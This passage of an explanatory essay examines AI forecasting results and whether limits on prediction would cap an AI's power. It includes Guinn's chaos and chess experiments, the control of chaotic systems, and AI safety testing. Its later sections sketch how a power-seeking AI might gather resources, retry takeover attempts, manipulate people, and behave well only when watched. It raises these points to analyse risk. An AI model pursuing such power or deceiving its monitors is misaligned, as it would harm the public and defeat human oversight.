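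The scores also don't measure how well AI systems predict the effects of a decision. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Forecasting experts who spoke to the blog expected AI systems to improve gradually, but thought they were still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

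The tests also provide little evidence about performative forecasts, which change the probability of the event they predict. Metaculus hides the bots' forecasts from the professionals, and an unpublished forecast can't affect the price of petrol. A good score therefore shows that a system can predict events that its forecast doesn't affect. People may increasingly use these systems to predict events that the forecasts do affect. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, told The Straits Times that AI forecasts are probably already having a small effect on markets, because some of his customers trade on them.

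### How the prediction stands

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams. That has been right so far, but only narrowly. In the best evidence, AI does about as well as the professionals, who are still slightly ahead. The cup is only weak evidence against the prediction, because its entrants aren't a trained team. Many of the questions in these tests are also about companies, prices or the weather, so none of the results is a clear test of geopolitical forecasting.

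Their explanation has held up less well. If people were near the limit of possible accuracy, AI systems should catch up with them and then level off. AI systems have caught up, faster than Metaculus projected. It's too early to tell whether they are levelling off, because the change from −1.25 to −0.26 is well within the noise. But the superforecasters' fivefold advantage in horizon, and the gains from extra reasoning in all eight models, suggest that at least some of the error people once attributed to chance came from forecasters who could have done better.

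Human and AI forecasting may also become hard to separate. Top human forecasters already use AI systems for research, and Riviere says he treats his firm's system as another forecaster on the team. A language model that reads hundreds of documents is more than the "simple automated tools" that the prediction allows for. If the professionals at Metaculus used such models, a tie between the teams would understate how far AI has surpassed people working alone.

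The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, which would remove the problem of the old human baseline. Tournament results would support Narayanan and Kapoor if the bots' lead stayed near zero over a series of tournaments, and would refute them if it grew from season to season on political questions against a team without language models.

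## Whether an AI needs long-range prediction to be dangerous

AI systems now forecast events weeks or months ahead about as well as the best human forecasters, and nobody knows how much further ahead they can forecast. Even if they can't forecast much further, their power might still grow, so a sceptic has to argue separately that limits on prediction would also limit power.

### The fullest version of the argument

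*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (Guinn, 2020) gives the most detailed case. The "singularity" is a hypothetical runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. Guinn assumes for the sake of argument that computers will keep getting exponentially more powerful. He holds that the purpose of intelligence is to predict the future and plan for it, so one agent is more intelligent than another if it predicts better and chooses better actions as a result. He then tries to show that exponentially more knowledge and computing bring only modest gains in prediction.

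Guinn's first experiment repeatedly replaces a number x with x² − 1.9, starting from 0.5. He treats x as an object's position in metres and each step as one second. If the starting measurement is wrong by an ångström, about the width of an atom, the forecast lasts 49 steps before it is off by more than 50%. A measurement a million times as precise extends this to 74 steps. Even an error as small as the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which Guinn takes as the smallest distance anyone could measure, makes the forecast last only 3.14 times as long as an error of an ångström does. In a simulation of three bodies moving under gravity, going from an ångström to the Planck length extends the forecast 5.6 times, from 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

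These figures agree with the horizon formula for chaotic systems. If a millionfold gain extends the horizon from 49 steps to 74, errors grow by about three quarters at each step.

The second experiment tests whether more computing helps where chaos is not the problem. Guinn had the chess program Stockfish play itself to produce 100 midgame positions. He then had it choose a move in each one, repeatedly doubling the number of positions it examined. At first, more search often changed its choice. Beyond about 2¹⁹ positions, or half a million, each doubling changed the move only about 5% of the time. Guinn treated the move chosen by a four-hour search of 2³⁴ positions as the best one. The program was as likely to find that move after examining 2²³ positions as after 2³⁰, which is 128 times as many.

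Guinn concludes that superintelligent machines' ability to predict and plan "may only be marginally better than human ability", so he thinks they are unlikely to outsmart and manipulate people.

### Where people are on the curve

Both experiments show diminishing returns. To conclude that a superintelligence would be only marginally better than people, Guinn also has to show that people have already reached the part of the curve where returns are small. But neither experiment measures how well people do.

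In the first experiment, a forecaster who can predict 49 steps ahead knows the rule exactly, calculates without mistakes and measures to the width of an atom. At the same rate of error growth, someone with a ruler accurate to a millimetre could predict about 20 steps. In the chess experiment, the curve flattens at half a million positions per move. No human player examines nearly that many, and a modern program that examines that many already beats the best human players. The returns therefore diminish well above the human level.

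The experiments also vary only measurement and search, although a planner can improve in other ways. Guinn is right that a better measurement barely improves the forecast that x will stay between −2 and 2, but someone who thinks about the rule can narrow that range. Since x² is never negative, x can't fall below −1.9, and it can't rise above 1.9² − 1.9, or 1.71. Guinn himself reports that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to judge chess positions with a neural network, "crushed" Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. He replies that neural networks also stop improving after enough training and that adding layers eventually stops helping, but a limit on one design doesn't show how good the next design can be.

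Guinn claims only that people are already close to the limit, so he avoids the objection that his argument would rule out human achievement. But people are still improving. Weather forecasts, for example, gained about three days of useful range in thirty years. Any evidence that humans are near the limit has to allow for this continuing progress.

Sotala gives some reasons to think there is a lot of room to improve on human forecasting. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so their longer horizon probably didn't come from considering vastly more factors. Sotala also cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. One professor predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism by tracking inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less skilled experts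 named only inflation and unemployment, and ran no simulation. A machine with more working memory could track many more causes and explore several lines of thought at once. Sotala admits that the size of this advantage is unclear, and the Polish example alone is too little evidence to determine it.

### What a small advantage is worth

Guinn concedes that even a small advantage can matter a great deal. He estimates that a chess player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games. He doesn't show how he got this figure, but it is plausible. In a game of 40 moves, such a player finds two better moves on average and has an 87% chance of finding at least one.

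The value of this advantage depends on how often the player can use it. Ignoring draws, someone who wins 60% of games has about a 98% chance of winning a match of 101 games, but a 40% chance of losing any single game. An AI system that trades shares or looks for flaws in software can try thousands of times, but one that tries to seize control of a government may not get a second attempt. A 60% chance of success is much less alarming if people would shut the system down after a failure.

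A slightly longer horizon can also be decisive. If two people bet on where Guinn's object will be, one with a horizon of 49 steps and the other with 74, both can predict its position at step 30 and neither can at step 90. At step 60 only the second can, so the second wins almost every bet. Guinn gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a machine that can predict prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate the market. A planner's advantage depends on how much further it can predict than its opponents, and whether events in that gap decide the outcome.

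As another reason for optimism, Guinn suggests that people can build machines that have no goals of their own and use them as tools against machines that have them. This could work, but it has little to do with the limits of prediction. The tools would have to be about as capable as the systems they oppose. People would also have to trust the tools and act on their advice quickly enough, and a contest decided in five seconds would leave no time to consult a tool and think about its answer.

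### Manipulating unpredictable people

Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim, that unpredictable people would be harder to manipulate, seems right for a plan that depends on a specific person reacting in a certain way next month.

Most manipulation needs much less precision. A fraudster who sends a million emails doesn't have to know who will reply, because he has a thousand victims if one person in a thousand does. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay on LessWrong objected that ordinary people already manipulate one another, so a manipulator doesn't need superhuman foresight.

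A manipulator can also adjust to how people respond. Another reader pointed out that if chaos in the brain makes an influence fade, the manipulator has to keep renewing it, so a retreat into nature might be enough to end it. That would protect someone who can get away, but not people who talk to the same AI system every day.

### Plans that work in many futures

A planner can also avoid having to predict the chaotic parts of the world, as skilled pinball players do. For example, a farmer who builds a reservoir doesn't need to know which summer will be dry.

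An AI system seeking power could prepare in the same way. Money, computers and allies are valuable in nearly every future, so it could gather them without knowing which future will come.

An AI can also make up for uncertainty by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 30% chance of working, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. But the attempts may not be independent. If people notice the first one and fix the weakness it used, the other nine may fail.

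Some goals also can't be reached without facing something unpredictable. A plan to take power from people must eventually deal with how they respond, which may be the hardest thing to predict. The planner then needs some way to cope with surprises.

### Correcting errors instead of predicting them

Many children can balance a broomstick upright on an open palm by watching it and moving their hand. Nobody who closes their eyes can expect it to stay there, because small errors grow exponentially.

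Let the error be the distance between the top of the stick and the point where it would balance. For simplicity, suppose that this distance doubles at every step. An error of one millimetre then grows to about a metre after ten steps. Now let someone measure the error at each step and make a correction:

next error = 2 × error − correction + disturbance

The best correction is twice the measured error. If the measurement were perfect, this would cancel the growth entirely. If it is wrong by up to a millimetre, the correction is wrong by up to two millimetres. A draught may add another millimetre. The next error is therefore at most

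2 × 1 + 1 = 3 millimetres

The same is true at every later step, because each correction starts from a new measurement. The stick stays within three millimetres of balance for as long as the corrections continue, although nobody could have predicted its exact position ten steps ahead.

The corrections don't have to be exact either. Without draughts or measurement errors, any correction between one and three times the error makes the next error smaller. Someone who pushes 40% too hard or too softly will still succeed.

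Researchers who study the control of chaotic systems use the same equation with a general growth factor λ in place of 2, as in *Improved control of delayed measured systems*. The broomstick isn't chaotic, but a chaotic system behaves in much the same way near a chosen path.

### Steering a chaotic system with small pushes

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to control chaotic systems. Such a system typically has infinitely many repeating paths. It never settles into any of them, because the slightest error drives it away, but it keeps passing close to each one. A controller waits until the system comes near a chosen path, then makes small adjustments to hold it there.

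The rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) is a simple example. If x is exactly 0.75, it stays at 0.75 forever. If it is slightly off, the error doubles at each step and changes sign. Treat the multiplier 4 as a dial that the controller can turn slightly. Near 0.75, changing the dial by about 10.7 times the error cancels the next error almost completely. *Existence of Unpredictable Solutions and Chaos* (2016) applies the same rule to a map of this kind. Starting from 0.757, the two paths are:

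| Step | x without control | x with control | Change to the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7570 | 0.7570 | +0.075 |
| 1 | 0.7358 | 0.7495 | −0.005 |
| 2 | 0.7776 | 0.7500 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.6918 | 0.7500 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.8529 | 0.7500 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.5019 | 0.7500 | 0.000 |

The largest change to the dial is less than 2% of its normal setting, and the changes soon shrink almost to nothing.

Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can be an advantage here. Small pushes can steer a chaotic system into any of many different motions, and the controller can later switch it to another, whereas a small push to a system that already follows a stable cycle makes only a small difference.

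The method has worked in the laboratory on a vibrating magnetic ribbon, an electrical circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and a chemical reaction (*Control Principles of Complex Networks*, 2015). *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) reports that related methods have controlled the beating of a rabbit's heart.

It also has several requirements:

- **Something to adjust.** The controller needs a dial that affects the system, and it can only choose among motions that the system already comes close to.
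- **Measurements.** The controller doesn't need the system's equations, but it does need a record of at least one measured quantity. It also needs a learning period in which to test how the system responds to the dial.
- **Patience.** Small pushes work only near the chosen path. In the example above, if the dial can change by at most 0.1, the controller has to wait about 70 steps on average before x comes close enough. If it can change by at most 0.01, the wait is about 700 steps. Boccaletti and colleagues describe ways of steering the system towards the path that can cut such waits by orders of magnitude.
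- **Little noise.** A large enough disturbance knocks the system off the path, and the controller has to wait for another chance.
- **Speed.** The controller has to measure, calculate and push before the error grows too large, which *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* identifies as a drawback with very fast systems.

Most of the successes involve small laboratory systems. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues described the control of patterns spread over space, such as turbulence, as an open question. Nobody has since learned to steer the weather with small pushes, and a society is harder to measure than the weather. Although the method shows that a planner can sometimes control a chaotic system without long-range prediction, it doesn't show that anyone could control a country this way.

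### When correction comes too late

Feedback reduces the need for foresight but doesn't remove it. In the broomstick example, the person acts on a fresh measurement. If the measurement is d steps old, she has to predict how the error has grown since then, and her mistakes grow with it. With the same measurement errors and draughts as before, the largest possible error is 2^(d+2) − 1 millimetres:

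| Age of the measurement | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 0 steps | 3 mm |
| 1 step | 7 mm |
| 5 steps | 13 cm |
| 10 steps | 4.1 m |

With a delay of ten steps, the stick may already have fallen. The controller therefore needs to predict only as far ahead as the delay, however long the whole plan lasts, but the usual limits on prediction apply over that time. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) deals with the same problem in systems that move too fast for the 1990 method. Its method calculates each push one or more cycles before it is needed.

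The sceptic's argument is strongest where feedback is slow or missing. Feedback can't help a planner that sends one message and then can't observe or influence the long chain of events that follows, as in the story of the boxed AI system that changes its listener's tone of voice.

Slow feedback also makes skills harder to learn. Sotala contrasts weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right, with intelligence analysts, who may never find out. He cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who agreed that reliable intuition requires a regular environment and quick, clear feedback. They thought long-term political forecasting had almost no such regularity. An AI system could learn from many thousands of cases at once, but it would still have to wait years to see the result of a five-year plan.

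Kahneman and Klein also gave poker and warfare as examples of activities that are regular but very uncertain. The best moves in either don't guarantee success, but they reliably make it more likely. If Kahneman and Klein are right, a planner could learn to fight wars better than people do without being able to predict how any particular war will end.

The need for experiments also slows a planner down. To control an unfamiliar system, a planner first has to change something in it and see what happens. A faster mind can design better experiments and learn more from each one, but it still has to wait for a crop to grow. A simulation can replace an experiment only if the planner already knows the system's rules well enough to simulate them. Experiments on people or institutions may also reveal what the planner is trying to do.

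Opponents who adapt are another obstacle, because they use feedback too. In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one reader argued that people who frequently check a situation can cancel a small push with much less intelligence than planning the push required. They can also make some decisions at random, using a source the planner can't influence, which makes it very hard for small pushes to add up.

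This works only if people notice the push and respond in time. A government that takes months to agree on a response may be unable to keep up with an AI system that revises its plans every minute. The side that observes and reacts faster gains more from feedback, so an AI system's speed may be more dangerous than its foresight.

### Predicting what an AI system will do

The limits on prediction also apply to the people who want to know whether an AI system is safe. If the world is too unpredictable for the system to foresee the results of its actions, its developers also can't foresee every situation the system will meet.

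In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that people can't precisely and consistently predict what a smarter system will do, even if they know its goals. He reasons that if a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

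The proof does not cover predictors who have help, such as an exact copy of the system. If the program makes no random choices, a tester can predict its decision without any cleverness by running the copy on the same input. But the tester has to know which inputs the system will receive, and those come from the outside world. The copy can therefore show what the system would do only in situations the tester has thought of.

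Yampolskiy's claim still allows some predictions about such systems. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. People can often predict the outcome of a capable system's actions better than the actions themselves. That is reassuring if the system's goals match theirs, but if not, they may be able to predict that they will lose without knowing what to defend against. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be completely safe, but people can still make it safer.

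Knowing a system's goals would help a lot, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that developers can't assume they know them. They imagine engineers who train a robot to find a red square in a maze. The robot may have learned to solve mazes, or it may have learned to like red floors, and its behaviour in the maze is the same either way. But if it likes red floors, it may start painting the ground once it has access to red paint. To find out what it has learned, the engineers need to predict its behaviour in situations that differ from its training, which is the problem they hoped to avoid by knowing its goals.

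Testing can only estimate how likely a system is to fail. If a system passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Over a million uses, that would be about 3,000 failures. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble the situations the system will face later.

Instead of relying on prediction, people can also release a system gradually, watch what it does, and correct or withdraw it when something goes wrong. This is how engineers manage many technologies they can't fully predict. It works if the early mistakes are small, visible and reversible, but not if the first serious mistake can't be undone or the harm appears only years later.

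It can also fail if the system behaves well only when it detects that people are watching. In the broomstick example, a wrong measurement leads directly to a wrong correction. Likewise, developers who rely on misleading observations could give a system more freedom when they should restrict it.
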